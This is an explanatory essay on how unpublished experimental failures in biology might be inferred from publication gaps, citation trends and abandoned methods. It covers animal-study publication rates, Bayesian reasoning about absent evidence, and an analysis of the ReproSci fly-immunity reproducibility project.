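# Inferring unreported experimental failures in biology from changed methods, falling citations and abandoned research

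## What is a silent failure, and how common is it?

A silent failure is an experiment or approach that did not work and whose failure nobody published. Suppose a laboratory gives a substance to a group of animals, dissects them, and finds that the substance never reached the part of the body where it should have acted. The team still hasn't answered its question, so it feels it has nothing to report and moves on. A second laboratory with the same idea finds no warning in the journals and may spend months discovering the same problem. *Measurement challenges and causes of incomplete results reporting of biomedical animal studies* (Bruckner, Wieschowski and colleagues, 2022) quotes an interviewee who had encountered a case like the first laboratory's.

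Some failures take much longer to recognise. In *When Nothing Works*, Shah (2026) recalls an experiment that gave no signal, despite an established protocol, fresh reagents and controls that had worked many times before. Shah repeated it, changed one variable at a time, checked concentrations and recalibrated the equipment, but months later still had no signal and no obvious mistake to fix.

Experience of silent failures is a large part of what senior scientists know. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, counts it as tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Colleagues share it in conversation, while journals mostly publish what worked. A tool that could recover it from the literature would help laboratories avoid some dead ends, but it might also help someone with harmful aims avoid them.

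The literature holds possible traces of silent failures. A laboratory changes its protocol from one paper to the next without giving a reason, citations to a technique fall, a journal retracts or corrects a paper, or publication on a whole line of research stops. These signs are public, but they are scattered over more papers than any person can read. That makes the search an obvious job for an AI agent, a language model that searches, reads, runs analyses and decides its own next steps. Given a question about a technique, an agent can compare methods across a large number of papers and follow up whatever looks odd, without a person directing each step.

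### Kinds of failure

Scientists use the word "failure" for at least four different things. One is a sound null result, in which the experiment ran properly, was large enough to detect an effect worth having, and found none. Another is a technical failure, in which the experiment never tested the idea because, for example, the substance did not arrive, the cells died, or, in a case from the interviews by Bruckner and colleagues, the air conditioning broke down mid-study.

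People also speak of failure when a published claim is false. The claim is in print, but other laboratories' attempts to build on it failed and went unreported. News of such an error can take years to spread. Springer Nature, a publisher that surveyed 11,069 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025, describes one case in *The benefits of sharing null results*. An associate professor of medicine had learned that a widely used method did not measure what its users thought, and that antibodies from several major companies were nearly useless. Two journal articles had mentioned this, but only briefly and years late. The professor estimated that earlier notice would have saved more than two years of work.

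Lastly, a laboratory may drop an approach that works because it costs too much, takes too long, or depends on the skills of someone who has left. Outsiders can mistake this for a silent failure because the papers stop in either case.

Even the people who ran an experiment can find it hard to tell a null result from a technical failure. Springer Nature's survey did not separate the two. Its definition, given in the *Appendices*, covers any outcome that does not confirm the desired hypothesis, including results too weak to support a conclusion. Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026) reports that authors of published papers still too readily treat a non-significant result as proof that no meaningful effect exists, when the experiment may simply have been unable to detect one. In *Animal researchers' views on the publication of negative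 results* (2025), a survey of 237 people who work with laboratory animals, 80% named a true absence of effect as a leading cause of negative results, 67% named small samples and 38% named mistakes in method or execution. About half thought that colleagues hold back negative results because they cannot tell whether the effect is absent or the experiment was at fault.

Lee's April 2026 classification divides failures into three types. Type A, methodological failure, covers flawed approaches, such as an unsuitable statistical test, a sample too small to detect the effect, or failure to control for a known confounder (an outside factor that could explain the result). Type B, the substantive null result, covers sound experiments with a negative outcome, such as a large clinical trial that finds no benefit or a careful replication that does not reproduce the original finding. Type C, ambiguous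 failure, covers cases where nobody can tell which of the two occurred. Shah's months without a signal probably belong there. The classification leaves out working approaches that researchers abandoned, because Lee considers only failures that a journal might publish.

What a later reader should do depends on the type of failure. A Type B result is a reason to leave the hypothesis alone, and Lee considers it almost always informative. A Type A failure provides little information about nature, since the idea may be good and a reader who fixes the method may succeed with it. Lee would publish such failures only where the error is common enough to justify a warning. A Type C failure shows that somebody tried and that a second attempt needs better controls. An agent that reported only "this approach probably failed" would therefore omit the type of failure, which the reader most needs to know.

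Lee calls the scheme preliminary and untested, and leaves open whether people can apply the categories consistently. Lee focuses on recorded failures, which could help correct the optimism that language models may pick up from published successes. Unrecorded failures must be harder to sort, since a laboratory that abandons a method leaves much the same evidence whichever of the three types of failure occurred.

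### How much work never reaches print

Counting unreported experiments requires a list of experiments made before the results were known. Animal research in Europe has such lists, because the law requires official approval of each project in advance.

The fullest count comes from the University Medical Center Utrecht. In *Publication rate in preclinical research*, van der Naald, Wenker and colleagues (2020) followed animal projects from three departments, which the ethics committee had approved in 2008 or 2009. Researchers gave access to 95 of 104 applications. Seven of these were for training or teaching and a technical fault made one inaccessible, which left 87. Laboratories never carried out 20 of the 87, so the study covers the other 67. In March 2016, about seven years after approval, two reviewers searched two large databases for publications that matched each project. Another search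 in 2019 found no new matches.

Of the 67 projects, 31 (46%) had led to at least one full paper, and 40 (60%) had led to a full paper or a conference abstract. The publications accounted for a smaller share of the animals, 1,471 of the 5,590 that the laboratories had used (26%). This share was lower for mice, rats and rabbits (23%) than for pigs, dogs and sheep (52%).

Most of the unreported animals in Utrecht came from projects that did lead to a publication. The 40 projects with a paper or abstract used 4,402 animals and accounted for about 2,900 of the roughly 4,100 that went unreported, or seven in ten. A search limited to projects that published nothing would therefore miss most of the unreported work.

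In 2018 the Utrecht team asked the researchers why they had not published, and got answers for 53 of the 67 projects. The most common reasons were that the results were not statistically significant, that the study was a pilot, and that the animal model had technical problems. The first may indicate a sound null result or only an inconclusive one, the third is a technical failure, and a pilot study could have succeeded or failed.

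The publication rate was somewhat higher at two German university medical centres than at Utrecht. In *Publication rates in animal research*, Wieschowski, Biernot and colleagues (2019) randomly sampled 210 protocols whose approval had ended between 2007 and 2013, and confirmed that the experiments had taken place for 158 of them. They found published results for 106 of the 158, or 67%. Part of the difference from Utrecht arises because the German team counted doctoral theses as publications; without theses, the rate drops to 58%. The team later asked the researchers who had run the projects to correct its findings. With those corrections, Deutsch, Heider and colleagues (2021) counted 120 published projects out of 172, or 70%, in *Web-based survey among animal researchers on publication practices and incentives*.

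Both groups counted a project as published if any part of it appeared. Bruckner and colleagues regard that measure as flawed because one approved project can contain many separate experiments and hundreds of animals. Counting single experiments is difficult, however, because German researchers include more experiments in their applications than they expect to run, to keep their options open. One interviewee described using only 30% of the approved animals. The Utrecht count avoids this problem because it started from animals that the laboratories had actually used, but it could still be inaccurate where a paper pooled animals from several projects.

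A newer cohort has a much lower publication rate, but many of its projects had less time to publish than the ones in Utrecht. Yi, Ruan and Wang (*BMC Veterinary Research*, 2026) examined 272 protocols entered in two public registries of animal studies by the end of 2024. Of 224 experiments, 97 finished within the planned time, and only 23 of those (24%) had reached full publication. The registries opened in 2018 and 2019, while in Utrecht the average gap between approval and first publication was two and a half years and the curve flattened only after five. Registration is also voluntary and rare. *Preregistration of Preclinical Animal Studies as a Tool for Refinement* (Kistermann, Strunk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two registries held 265 and 262 public entries as of May 2026, compared with more than 530,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register of clinical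 trials. The Dutch and German approval files are old but still the better evidence, though they cover only animal work at three medical centres. Experiments on cells or molecules usually need no such approval and leave no comparable list.

### Unpublished does not mean failed

The usual explanation for missing results is the file-drawer effect, a term dating to the psychologist Robert Rosenthal in 1979, in which researchers publish what worked and put the rest away. The best-known measurement covers 221 survey experiments run through a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. Mervis's *Why Null Results Rarely See the Light of Day* reported that researchers never submitted almost two-thirds of the experiments with null findings, and published only 21% of the null findings. Of the experiments with strong results, they wrote up 96% and published 62%. *The file drawer problem in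 social science survey experiments* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2025) examined later projects from the same programme and found the same effect, which arose from scholars' own decisions not to write up their results.

In Springer Nature's survey, 60% of biologists had worked on a project that produced solely or mostly null results. *Current practices in sharing null results* reports that, across all fields, 68% of researchers with null results had shared them in some way, but only 30% had ever submitted a paper based on them. Private messages and conference talks were each slightly more common than submitting a paper, so a few dozen insiders may know about a failure that never appeared in a journal. People with strong feelings about null results were probably more likely to answer, so the true rate of sharing may be lower.

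Other evidence counts against the file drawer as a general explanation. *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) traced 5,057 hypotheses that economists had registered in advance between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years later, only 42% had publicly available results. Of those results, 64% were null, and the study found little sign that null results were missing more often than others. Jeremy Fox's Dynamic Ecology post *What if publication bias isn't that?* (2026) describes Julia Koricheva's 2003 study of Finnish and Swedish doctoral theses in ecology, which found that non-significant results were no more common in unpublished chapters than in published ones. The chapters mostly went unpublished because the students had run out of time or moved on to another subject.

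Systematic reviews of animal studies are a useful comparison because they involve no bench work that could go wrong. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* (2025) followed 1,365 registered plans for such reviews and found that 694 (51%) had led to a publication. Some of the unpublished reviews may have reached unwelcome conclusions, but lack of time, lack of money and changed priorities could explain much of the non-publication without any failure.

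Deutsch and colleagues obtained reasons for only 15 of the German animal projects that had no publications. Six had run into methodological problems, six had never taken place, two were unfinished and one involved a patent. By the researchers' own account, 40% of the 15 were failures, or two-thirds if the six that never took place are excluded. Fifteen cases are too few to show which figure is more accurate elsewhere, but they do show how much the estimate depends on knowing whether anyone did the experiment.

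The closest thing to a direct estimate of silent failure comes from the 237 respondents in *Animal researchers' views on the publication of negative results*. They estimated that about a third of their experiments end negatively and that less than a quarter of those could be published. Together, these estimates imply that about one experiment in four ends negatively and is never reported. These are impressions from people who chose to take part, and "negative" here includes both null results and botched experiments.

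Fox concludes from the mixed evidence that published studies cannot support estimates of what the unpublished ones found, because every such estimate assumes a reason why they went unpublished. The economists' project tested an alternative, contacting authors directly. This raised the share of hypotheses with available results by 6.2 percentage points and cut the share with neither a result nor an explanation by 16.4 points, which suggests that many authors could still say what had happened to the work.

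## When is silence evidence of failure?

A reader who cannot ask scientists what became of their work has only the published record, which often shows no second paper from the laboratory and no sign that anyone else took up the method. This silence is evidence of failure only to the extent that success would probably have led to further publications. Five years without a second paper suggests failure if nearly every approach that works leads to one in that time, but it is weak evidence if most working approaches also end after a single paper.

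### Missing evidence in philosophy

Absence of evidence is usually evidence of absence, contrary to the literal meaning of the saying popularised by the astronomer Carl Sagan. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Tracks are more likely if a bear has visited, so someone who looks and finds none should think a visit at least slightly less likely. The general rule, which Strevens (2008) calls the "risk principle" in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, is that if finding something would support a hypothesis, failing to find it must count against that hypothesis. A reader who would treat a follow-up paper as a sign that an approach worked must therefore treat the lack of one as a sign that it didn't.

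Sober, to whom Strevens was replying, thought that missing evidence usually counts for very little. His main example was the search for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. Few animals become fossils and expeditions find few of those, so finding none is unsurprising whether or not the intermediate form existed.

Archaeologists are often in a better position to draw conclusions from missing evidence. *Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019) describes the 1930s excavation of Et-Tell in Palestine, which scholars generally took to be the biblical city of Ai. Excavators found remains from earlier and later periods but almost nothing from the Middle or Late Bronze Age, and many scholars concluded that the conquest described in the Book of Joshua had not happened. The inference was strong because people who live in one place for a generation leave a great deal of broken pottery, and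 pottery lasts. Wallach contrasts this with the coelacanth, a fish that disappears from the fossil record 66 million years ago but was found alive in the twentieth century.

Wallach draws on two philosophers, Douglas Walton and Sanford Goldberg, who independently argued that people can reasonably infer from silence that something is false only if they can say that good evidence of it would have turned up by now if it were true. Goldberg calls this epistemic coverage, and *The epistemology of absence-based inference* also starts from it. A national newspaper has good coverage of whether a famous baseball team has moved to another state, but poor coverage of whether a particular laboratory has stopped using a particular method.

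Scientific papers survive much better than fossils, so gaps in their coverage arise mainly earlier, when people decide what to write. The historian David Henige, whom Wallach cites, observed that a past event reaches a modern reader only if somebody witnessed it, recorded it, preserved the record, found it and understood it. Similarly, a reader learns of an approach's success only if somebody continues the work, writes it up and gets it accepted, a database indexes the paper, and the reader recognises it as a follow-up even if the method has a new name. If each of those five steps had an 85% chance (an invented figure), only 44% of successes would leave a trace the reader could find.

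### From a sign to a probability

Bayes' rule turns the principle into arithmetic. It needs two quantities. The base rate is the share of cases in a population that have the property sought, before considering any sign; here it is the share of approaches that fail. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a sign is if the approach failed than if it worked. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that the approach failed divided by the chance that it worked:

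odds of failure after the sign = odds of failure before the sign × likelihood ratio

A sign with a ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 makes failure less likely.

In an example with invented numbers, 30% of approaches in a field fail. No follow-up paper appears for 80% of the failures and 40% of the successes, so the likelihood ratio of a missing follow-up is 80/40, or 2. A missing follow-up therefore doubles the odds of failure from 30/70, or 0.43, to 0.86, which raises the probability of failure from 30% to 46%. An approach with no follow-up is still more likely to have worked than failed.

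In a hypothetical set of 100 approaches, 30 fail, and 24 of those have no follow-up. The other 70 succeed, but 28 of those have no follow-up either. A reader who flagged every silent approach as a failure would flag 52 and be right about 24, a precision of 46%. The reader would also catch 24 of the 30 real failures, a sensitivity of 80%.

Deutsch and colleagues asked about 15 unpublished German projects. Flagging all 15 as failures would have had a precision of 40%. Those projects are not enough to calculate the sensitivity, which also depends on how many failures occurred within projects that published something.

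The base rate matters as much as the sign. If only 5% of approaches failed, the same likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the chance of failure to just under 10%, and about nine out of ten flagged approaches would not have failed. Screening papers for future retractions has this problem because retractions are rare. To be 90% confident that an approach failed, a reader needs a combined likelihood ratio of 21 if the base rate is 30%, and 171 if it is 5%.

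Among the survey experiments that Mervis described, 79% of the null findings and 38% of the strong ones went unpublished, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. The economists' registered hypotheses and the Nordic ecology theses showed little or no such difference, so their ratio would be close to 1. If researchers published successes and failures at the same rate, silence would not be evidence of failure, however complete the search. All three comparisons concern null results from studies already known to exist, and the ratio for technical failures in biology could be higher or lower.

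*Learning From What You Don't Observe* (2013) explains what can be inferred when a report doesn't mention a medical symptom. If people always report the symptom when they have it, its absence from the report makes it almost certain that they don't have it. As the chance of reporting it falls towards zero, its absence from the report becomes uninformative.

Wallach's formula, which builds on Sober's, separates the existence of a trace from the chance of finding it:

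likelihood ratio = (1 − αq) / (1 − αp)

In research, p is the chance that a successful approach leads to a follow-up paper, q is the chance that a failed one does, and α is the chance that a search finds the paper if it exists. Wallach sets p at 1 and q at 0.1 to compare fossil hunting with excavation. The ratio is only 1.1 when α is 0.1, as it might be for fossils, but about 5 when α is 0.8, as in a careful dig.

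In the invented example, p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, so the ratio is 2 if the search finds every follow-up. If it found only half of them, the ratio would fall to 1.3 and the chance of failure to 36%. Even with a perfect search and no follow-ups to failed approaches, the ratio would be only 2.5 and the chance of failure 52%, because 40% of successes also have no follow-up.

When nobody can estimate how much a search misses, a cruder correction is to raise the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1, with lower powers for less complete evidence. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper about proof in court, suggests this for a murder case with strong clues but no body. A power of one half would turn a ratio of 2 into 1.4. The choice of power is a guess, whereas a researcher can measure α by checking how many known follow-ups the search finds.

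Strevens's main objection applies even to a perfect search. The chance of finding nothing when there was something to find depends on many background assumptions, and reasonable people disagree about them. One biologist might think that 40% of successful approaches get no follow-up, while another thinks 70%. The second biologist's likelihood ratio is 1.14, which puts the chance of failure at 33%, barely above the base rate. Both agree that silence is evidence of failure, but Strevens argues that this is worthless unless they also agree on how strong the evidence is, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the thing never existed or the search was too short. In research, at least, someone could settle part of the disagreement by taking approaches known to have worked and counting how many got no follow-up.

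### Signs that share a cause

If citations to the silent approach have also fallen, and such a fall has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiplying again raises the odds of failure from 0.86 to 1.29, or a 56% chance.

That multiplication is valid only if the fall in citations adds new information, and it may add very little. A laboratory that continues a line of work cites its own earlier papers and draws new readers to them, so when the follow-up papers stop, citations tend to fall whether or not the approach failed. A reader who has already counted the missing follow-up needs to know how much more often citations fall for silent failures than for silent successes. If they fall for 66% of silent failures and 60% of silent successes, the ratio is 1.1, and the chance of failure is 49% instead of 56%.

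The original ratio of 1.5 can still be right for the field as a whole. If citations fall for 24% of the approaches that have a follow-up, whether or not they failed, then across all approaches they fall for 58% of failures and 38% of successes, a ratio of 1.5. Most of that gap exists only because failures have fewer follow-ups, which the reader has already taken into account. The correct way to combine two signs is to multiply the ratio for one by the ratio for the other among cases where the first is present.

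Treating related signs as independent causes errors that grow quickly with the number of signs, and an AI agent can collect many. Five further signs with an apparent likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise the chance of failure from 46% to 87% if the agent treated them as independent. If each sign's ratio were only 1.1 after accounting for the others, the chance would be 58%. The departure of one skilled researcher could produce several signs at once, even if the approach had not failed. The papers could stop, citations could fall, and the next person to run the experiment could change the protocol.

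Requiring both signs before flagging a failure doesn't help much either. In the example, it would raise precision from 46% to 49% but lower sensitivity from 80% to 53%, so the reader would miss a third of the failures they would have caught using silence alone.

### Other explanations for silence

The table lists the main reasons the 28 silent successes in the example might have gone silent, the evidence each reason would probably leave, and an invented number of cases for each.

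| Why a working approach goes silent | What a reader would expect to find | Silent successes (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| It became routine | Other papers use it in their methods sections, often without citing the original | 8 |
| A better method replaced it | Papers that compare the two methods and report that the old one worked, but more slowly or at higher cost | 6 |
| The money ran out | The grant ends, and unrelated projects in the same laboratory stop too | 5 |
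| A key person left | The work stops when one author moves, and may resume at that author's new address | 4 |
| The results became secret | Patent applications, or authors who have moved to a company | 2 |
| The search missed the follow-up | A second database, or a search under another name, finds it | 3 |

An observation is useful if it would be common under one explanation and rare under another. Falling citations help little because almost every explanation in the table could produce them. A reader who learns from grant records, which are more useful, that the laboratory kept its money and staff can set aside the nine successes that stopped for lack of either, along with, say, three failures from laboratories with the same troubles. That leaves 21 failures and 19 successes, and raises the chance of failure from 46% to 53%. If a search of methods sections then shows that nobody uses the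 approach routinely, the reader can also remove eight successes and perhaps one failure that people use without knowing it is faulty. The chance of failure is now 65%. These two checks raised it by 19 percentage points, compared with about two for the fall in citations.

Routine use doesn't prove that a method works. Many laboratories used the faulty method that the professor described in Springer Nature's survey. The explanations can also overlap. A laboratory may lose its grant because the approach failed, so a reader who sets the case aside because of the lost grant would miss a real failure. Surveys of why projects stop give some figures on how often each explanation is true.

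Replacement by a better method is probably the hardest explanation to separate from failure, because in both cases the laboratory keeps working on the same question and drops the old technique. A published comparison would help, since a team that replaced a working method has good reason to show how much better the new one is, while a team whose old method never worked has no results to compare. But many laboratories switch without publishing a comparison, so its absence should be weighed by the same rule as any other silence.

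Secrecy can make silence uninformative. Stephens extends the bear example with a friend in the cabin who always covers up tracks. Anyone who knows about the friend learns nothing from clean snow, because it would be clean whether or not a bear had passed. Likewise, if a company publishes nothing about its methods, good or bad, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The last row of the table depends on the reader's own work because, as Stephens points out, absence counts only for someone who has searched. Two recent tests for AI systems have similar requirements. *GroundEval* (2026) includes questions such as whether anyone wrote a report after a particular incident. When the answer is "no", the agent must also have looked in the places where the report should have been. The test is designed to catch agents that give up after one empty result. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) makes language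 models choose between a certified negative and "unknown". An agent that has covered only some of a laboratory's papers should answer "unknown".

Even a thorough search supports a conclusion only about the places it covered. Wallach gives the example of the long-held view that people reached the Americas no earlier than about 13,500 years ago. That view rested partly on the absence of older remains at many sites, and later finds elsewhere have strongly challenged it. Similarly, one laboratory's silence may show that it stopped using an approach, but other groups could have continued it successfully.

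### Hindsight and selection

People who believe they can spot hidden failures usually have examples in mind, and those examples are a biased sample. A correct suspicion leads to a retraction, an argument or at least a story to tell at conferences, but if the silent approach had worked all along, usually nothing happens and people forget they doubted it. In the earlier example, 24 of the 52 silent approaches had failed. If the truth eventually comes out for eight of the failures and two of the successes (also invented numbers), a reader who learns from those ten cases will conclude that silence means failure 80% of the time, when the real figure is 46%.

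Hindsight also distorts estimates of each sign's likelihood ratio. Someone who knows that an approach failed will search its papers for a changed protocol or an odd omission, and will probably find one. Few people read the papers of a successful approach that way. If 60% of failures and 60% of successes contain an unexplained change, the true ratio is 1 and the sign doesn't help tell them apart. But a reader who finds every such change among the failures and only half of them among the successes will count 60% and 30%, and will estimate the ratio as 2.

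Anyone who already knows that the professor's method was faulty can find the two articles that mentioned the problem and read them as clear warnings. Before the outcome was known, they would have been two brief remarks among many, a lot of which were about methods that turned out to be fine. A fair estimate of how well such remarks predict failure has to include all of those other methods, and the person collecting the remarks must not know which methods failed.

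## How often do claims that nobody followed up turn out to be wrong?

An unchallenged claim is a published claim that no later study has confirmed, contradicted or tried to test. To measure how many are wrong, someone would have to list every claim in a field, pick out the ones with no follow-up, and test a random sample of them. The closest attempt is ReproSci, a project led by the immunologist Bruno Lemaitre at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. It covered research on how fruit flies fight bacteria and fungi, but its sample was not random.

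*A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreproducibility* (Lemaitre, Popelka and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,006 major claims from 400 papers published between 1959 and 2011. Hannah Westlake, a researcher in Lemaitre's laboratory, extracted the claims and looked for later work on each one, and Lemaitre reviewed her verdicts. Even the newest papers had been out for about 14 years, long enough for other laboratories to respond.

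Based on the literature alone, 603 claims were verified, 31 were challenged (later work contradicted them), and 87 had partial or conflicting support. The remaining 285, or 28%, were unchallenged. Several laboratories then tested 45 of the unchallenged claims, and 38 failed. This raised the number of challenged claims to 69, or 7% of the total. After these tests, 61% of all claims were verified and 24% were still unchallenged.

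### What 45 tests can show

Of the 45 claims tested, 84% failed, but that rate doesn't apply to unchallenged claims in general because of how the project chose them. It picked 31 because they looked suspicious, and all of them failed. It picked the other 14 because they were fairly easy to test, and seven of those failed. If it had picked 14 suspicious claims and 31 easy-to-test ones, the same failure rates within each group would have given an overall rate of about 66%.

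The 14 easy claims are a better guide to ordinary unchallenged claims, but 14 is a small sample. Seven of them failed, which gives a 95% interval of about 27% to 73%, so the result is about equally consistent with a true failure rate of one in three or two in three.

Claims that are easy to test may also be wrong at a different rate from the rest. Westlake, David and colleagues write on the project's website, *Fly immunity*, that many of the unchallenged claims are difficult to test with traditional genetic methods. An easy claim that stays untested for over a decade is more suspicious than a difficult one, which may have gone untested only because nobody had the tools. That would make the easy claims wrong more often. But the original team also has more chances to make mistakes in a difficult experiment, so the difficult claims could instead be wrong more often.

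The tests alone show that 38 of the 285 claims, or 13%, failed. Any higher estimate depends on assumptions about the 240 that nobody tested. Westlake and Lemaitre judged 111 of these consistent with current knowledge and 22 inconsistent, and they couldn't place the other 107. Lemaitre and colleagues then counted the consistent claims as true, and the inconsistent claims and half of the rest as false. On that basis, they estimated that about 14% of all 1,006 claims are wrong. Under the same assumptions, about 40% of the 285 are wrong. That could be too low, since a false claim can be consistent with current knowledge.

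The table shows how much the answer depends on the untested claims.

| Assumption about the 240 untested claims | Wrong claims among the 285 | Share wrong | Likelihood ratio of having no follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None is wrong | 38 | 13% | 1.9 |
| 27% are wrong (low end of the interval) | 103 | 36% | 3.3 |
| Lemaitre and colleagues' assumptions | 114 | 40% | 3.5 |
| 50% are wrong, as in the easy tests | 158 | 55% | 4.8 |
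| 73% are wrong (high end of the interval) | 213 | 75% | 8.2 |

The last column compares how often wrong and correct claims went without a follow-up. It leaves out the 87 claims with partial or conflicting support and assumes the published verdicts on the others are correct. Under the three middle assumptions, the lack of a follow-up multiplies the odds that a claim is wrong by three to five. That is stronger evidence than the ratio of 2 in the previous section's invented example, mainly because most correct claims in this field got a follow-up.

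These ratios could be too high, because the published verdicts may be biased. Later papers contradicted only 4% of the claims they addressed, while half of the easy claims failed in the project's own tests. A reviewer for *eLife* suggested that laboratories might tend to find what earlier papers had reported, or might publish a follow-up mainly when it agreed. In that case, some of the 603 verified claims are wrong too, and a lack of follow-up distinguishes wrong claims from correct ones less well than the table suggests. Lemaitre and colleagues maintain in their published reply that most verified claims are solid, but they added confirmation bias as a possible explanation to the discussion in their revised paper, *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability* (2026).

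### What the experts already knew

If the 31 suspicious claims were a random sample of everything the experts might have suspected, 31 failures out of 31 would imply a true failure rate of 89% or higher. The experts were clearly much better at finding wrong claims than a reader who relied only on the absence of follow-up, though it is less clear that they found them by reading.

The first version of the paper described these claims as suspicious in light of the existing literature. When a reviewer asked for details, Lemaitre and colleagues listed three kinds of suspicious claim: those that Lemaitre's laboratory had already tested without success, those whose validity people debated at meetings, and those that appeared in high-ranking journals but had no follow-up. In their reply, they didn't say how many of the 31 belonged to each kind. In an interview for EPFL's *Scientists investigate 400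 biological cold cases*, Lemaitre said that he had built up a mental list of problematic studies over the years.

So for some of the 31, the project's test confirmed an unreported failure that insiders had already seen. This is little evidence of whether an outsider could work out the same failures from papers, because an AI agent that reads only journals would have no access to the laboratory's earlier attempts or to most of what people said at meetings.

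An agent could use the third kind of evidence, a prominent claim with no follow-up. Of the 31 suspicious claims, 26 came from high-impact journals or from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, which the project calls "trophy journals". Claims in these journals went unchallenged less often than others, so it is more surprising when one does. Lemaitre and colleagues think the combination of a prominent journal and no follow-up is probably the most useful warning sign. The reasoning is good, but the 26 failures can't show how well the sign works alone, because failed attempts and talk among colleagues also helped to select them.

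The people running the tests probably knew which claims were under suspicion. Westlake and Lemaitre drew up the first list, and laboratories with the right expertise, including Lemaitre's, did the experiments. The published methods don't mention blinding, and according to the paper, confirmation bias from the initial suspicion "cannot be entirely excluded". A tester who expects a claim to fail may accept a negative result without checking whether the experiment worked.

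The experts also missed many wrong claims. Seven of the 14 claims that the project chose for convenience were also wrong. If half of the untested claims are wrong, the experts' 31 correct suspicions make up only about 20% of the 158 wrong claims. Under Lemaitre and colleagues' own assumptions, the share is 27%. The experts' suspicions therefore had very high precision but low sensitivity, at least among the claims they chose to test.

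### How reliable are the 38 failures?

The project mostly used conceptual replication, which tests a claim with a different method from the original. For example, a laboratory might examine flies with a newly made mutation in a gene that the first team had studied by other means. Westlake and colleagues repeated the original method only where no suitable newer tool existed. A failed test therefore counts against the general claim, but the original measurements may still be repeatable.

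A claim can be wrong even when its experiment replicates. One paper reported that a particular gene restrains part of the fly's immune response. The project got the same result with the same mutant flies. But the effect disappeared in flies with an independent mutation of the same gene, which suggests that something else in the first flies' genetic background had caused it. Anyone inferring a "failure" therefore has to specify whether they mean that the published data could not be reproduced or that the claim was wrong.

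Westlake and colleagues' companion paper, *Reproducibility of Scientific Claims in Drosophila Immunity* (2026), reports the individual experiments and suggests methodological causes for many of the failures. Its *eLife* reviewers disagreed about the quality of the tests. One found the work rigorous and thought the data supported the conclusions. Another objected that the experiments generally used small samples and few repeats, often without statistical analysis. These are serious weaknesses when nearly all the conclusions are negative. The same reviewer thought each test should be at least as large as the study it was meant to refute.

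The same reviewer pointed to a test that seemed to show a difference in the same direction as in the original paper, but the test was too small to analyse and had not been repeated. In another test, the method for switching off a gene had not worked, so the result couldn't be used as evidence against the original claim. A different reviewer noticed that one experiment had tested whether a protein helps cells swallow bacteria, but the original paper had claimed only that it helps cells bind them.

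These complaints concerned the first version of the companion paper, and they don't show that most of the 38 verdicts are wrong. But a few errors could substantially change the failure rate among the easy claims, which would fall from 50% to 36% if two of the seven failure verdicts were wrong.

The verdicts based on literature also depended heavily on two people, Westlake and Lemaitre. Lemaitre was a co-author of 44 of the 400 papers, and the project did not measure how often the two agreed in their judgements. One reviewer called the study an expert assessment of the literature rather than a set of independent replications. Lemaitre and colleagues partly accept that description but say they did not take papers at face value. For example, they classed one claim as challenged even though its paper had more than 600 citations. They also opened the database to the whole field in July 2023, and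 changed only three verdicts in response to comments from other scientists. This is somewhat reassuring, but many laboratory heads were reluctant to take part or uninterested, so a lack of objections doesn't amount to agreement.

### Who leaves claims unchallenged?

The project divided the 156 laboratory heads into 65 who kept working on fly immunity and 91 who entered the field briefly and left. Of the claims made by those who left, 32% were unchallenged, compared with 19% for those who stayed. The difference remained after the analysis adjusted for journal, university and other factors.

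Lemaitre and colleagues take this as a sign that the visitors' work is less reliable, since unchallenged claims fail more often. The direct evidence is weak, because later studies or the project's own tests contradicted 8.2% of the visitors' claims and 6.1% of the others', a gap that could easily be due to chance. Much of the lack of follow-up could also occur without any failure, because laboratories that leave the field don't follow up their own work. About 44 of the verified claims were confirmed only by the original laboratory. If all 44 came from people who stayed, and would otherwise have gone unchallenged, they would explain about seven of the 13 percentage points between the groups. A lack of follow-up is therefore weaker evidence of failure when the authors worked in the field only briefly.

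Wrong claims were also concentrated among a few authors. The top 10% of first authors, who usually do the experiments, accounted for 74% of the challenged claims, and the top 10% of last authors, who usually run the laboratory, accounted for 71%. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was 0.88 for first authors and 0.86 for last authors.

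These figures overstate how concentrated the challenged claims were. A reviewer pointed out that there were only 69 challenged claims and 289 first authors, so most authors would have none even if the claims were spread as widely as possible. If 69 authors had one each, the index would still be 0.76. Lemaitre and colleagues responded by shuffling the verdicts at random a million times. Even when claims from the same paper stayed together, the concentration was greater than expected by chance among first authors (p = 0.015), but not among last authors (p = 0.127). The apparent pattern across laboratories could therefore come from single papers that contained several wrong claims. An author's record may be somewhat informative, but this study gives little reason to distrust a whole laboratory because one of its papers failed.

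The university's rank was the most striking predictor of whether a claim was challenged. In the revised analysis, the odds of a challenge were 3.7 times as high for papers from universities in the world's top 50 as for papers from unranked institutions. The interval was wide, from 1.5 to 9.3, but the association remained after several changes to the method.

The association with leading universities was no longer clear when Lemaitre and colleagues returned all 45 claims the project had tested to the unchallenged group. The ratio fell to 1.4, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.9. Only 28 challenged claims remained in that analysis, too few to rule out a real effect. But the project had deliberately looked in prominent journals, where researchers at leading universities publish more often, so the association may partly reflect which claims the experts decided to test. An agent trained on these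 verdicts could learn to distrust famous universities only because of where Lemaitre and Westlake looked for suspicious claims.

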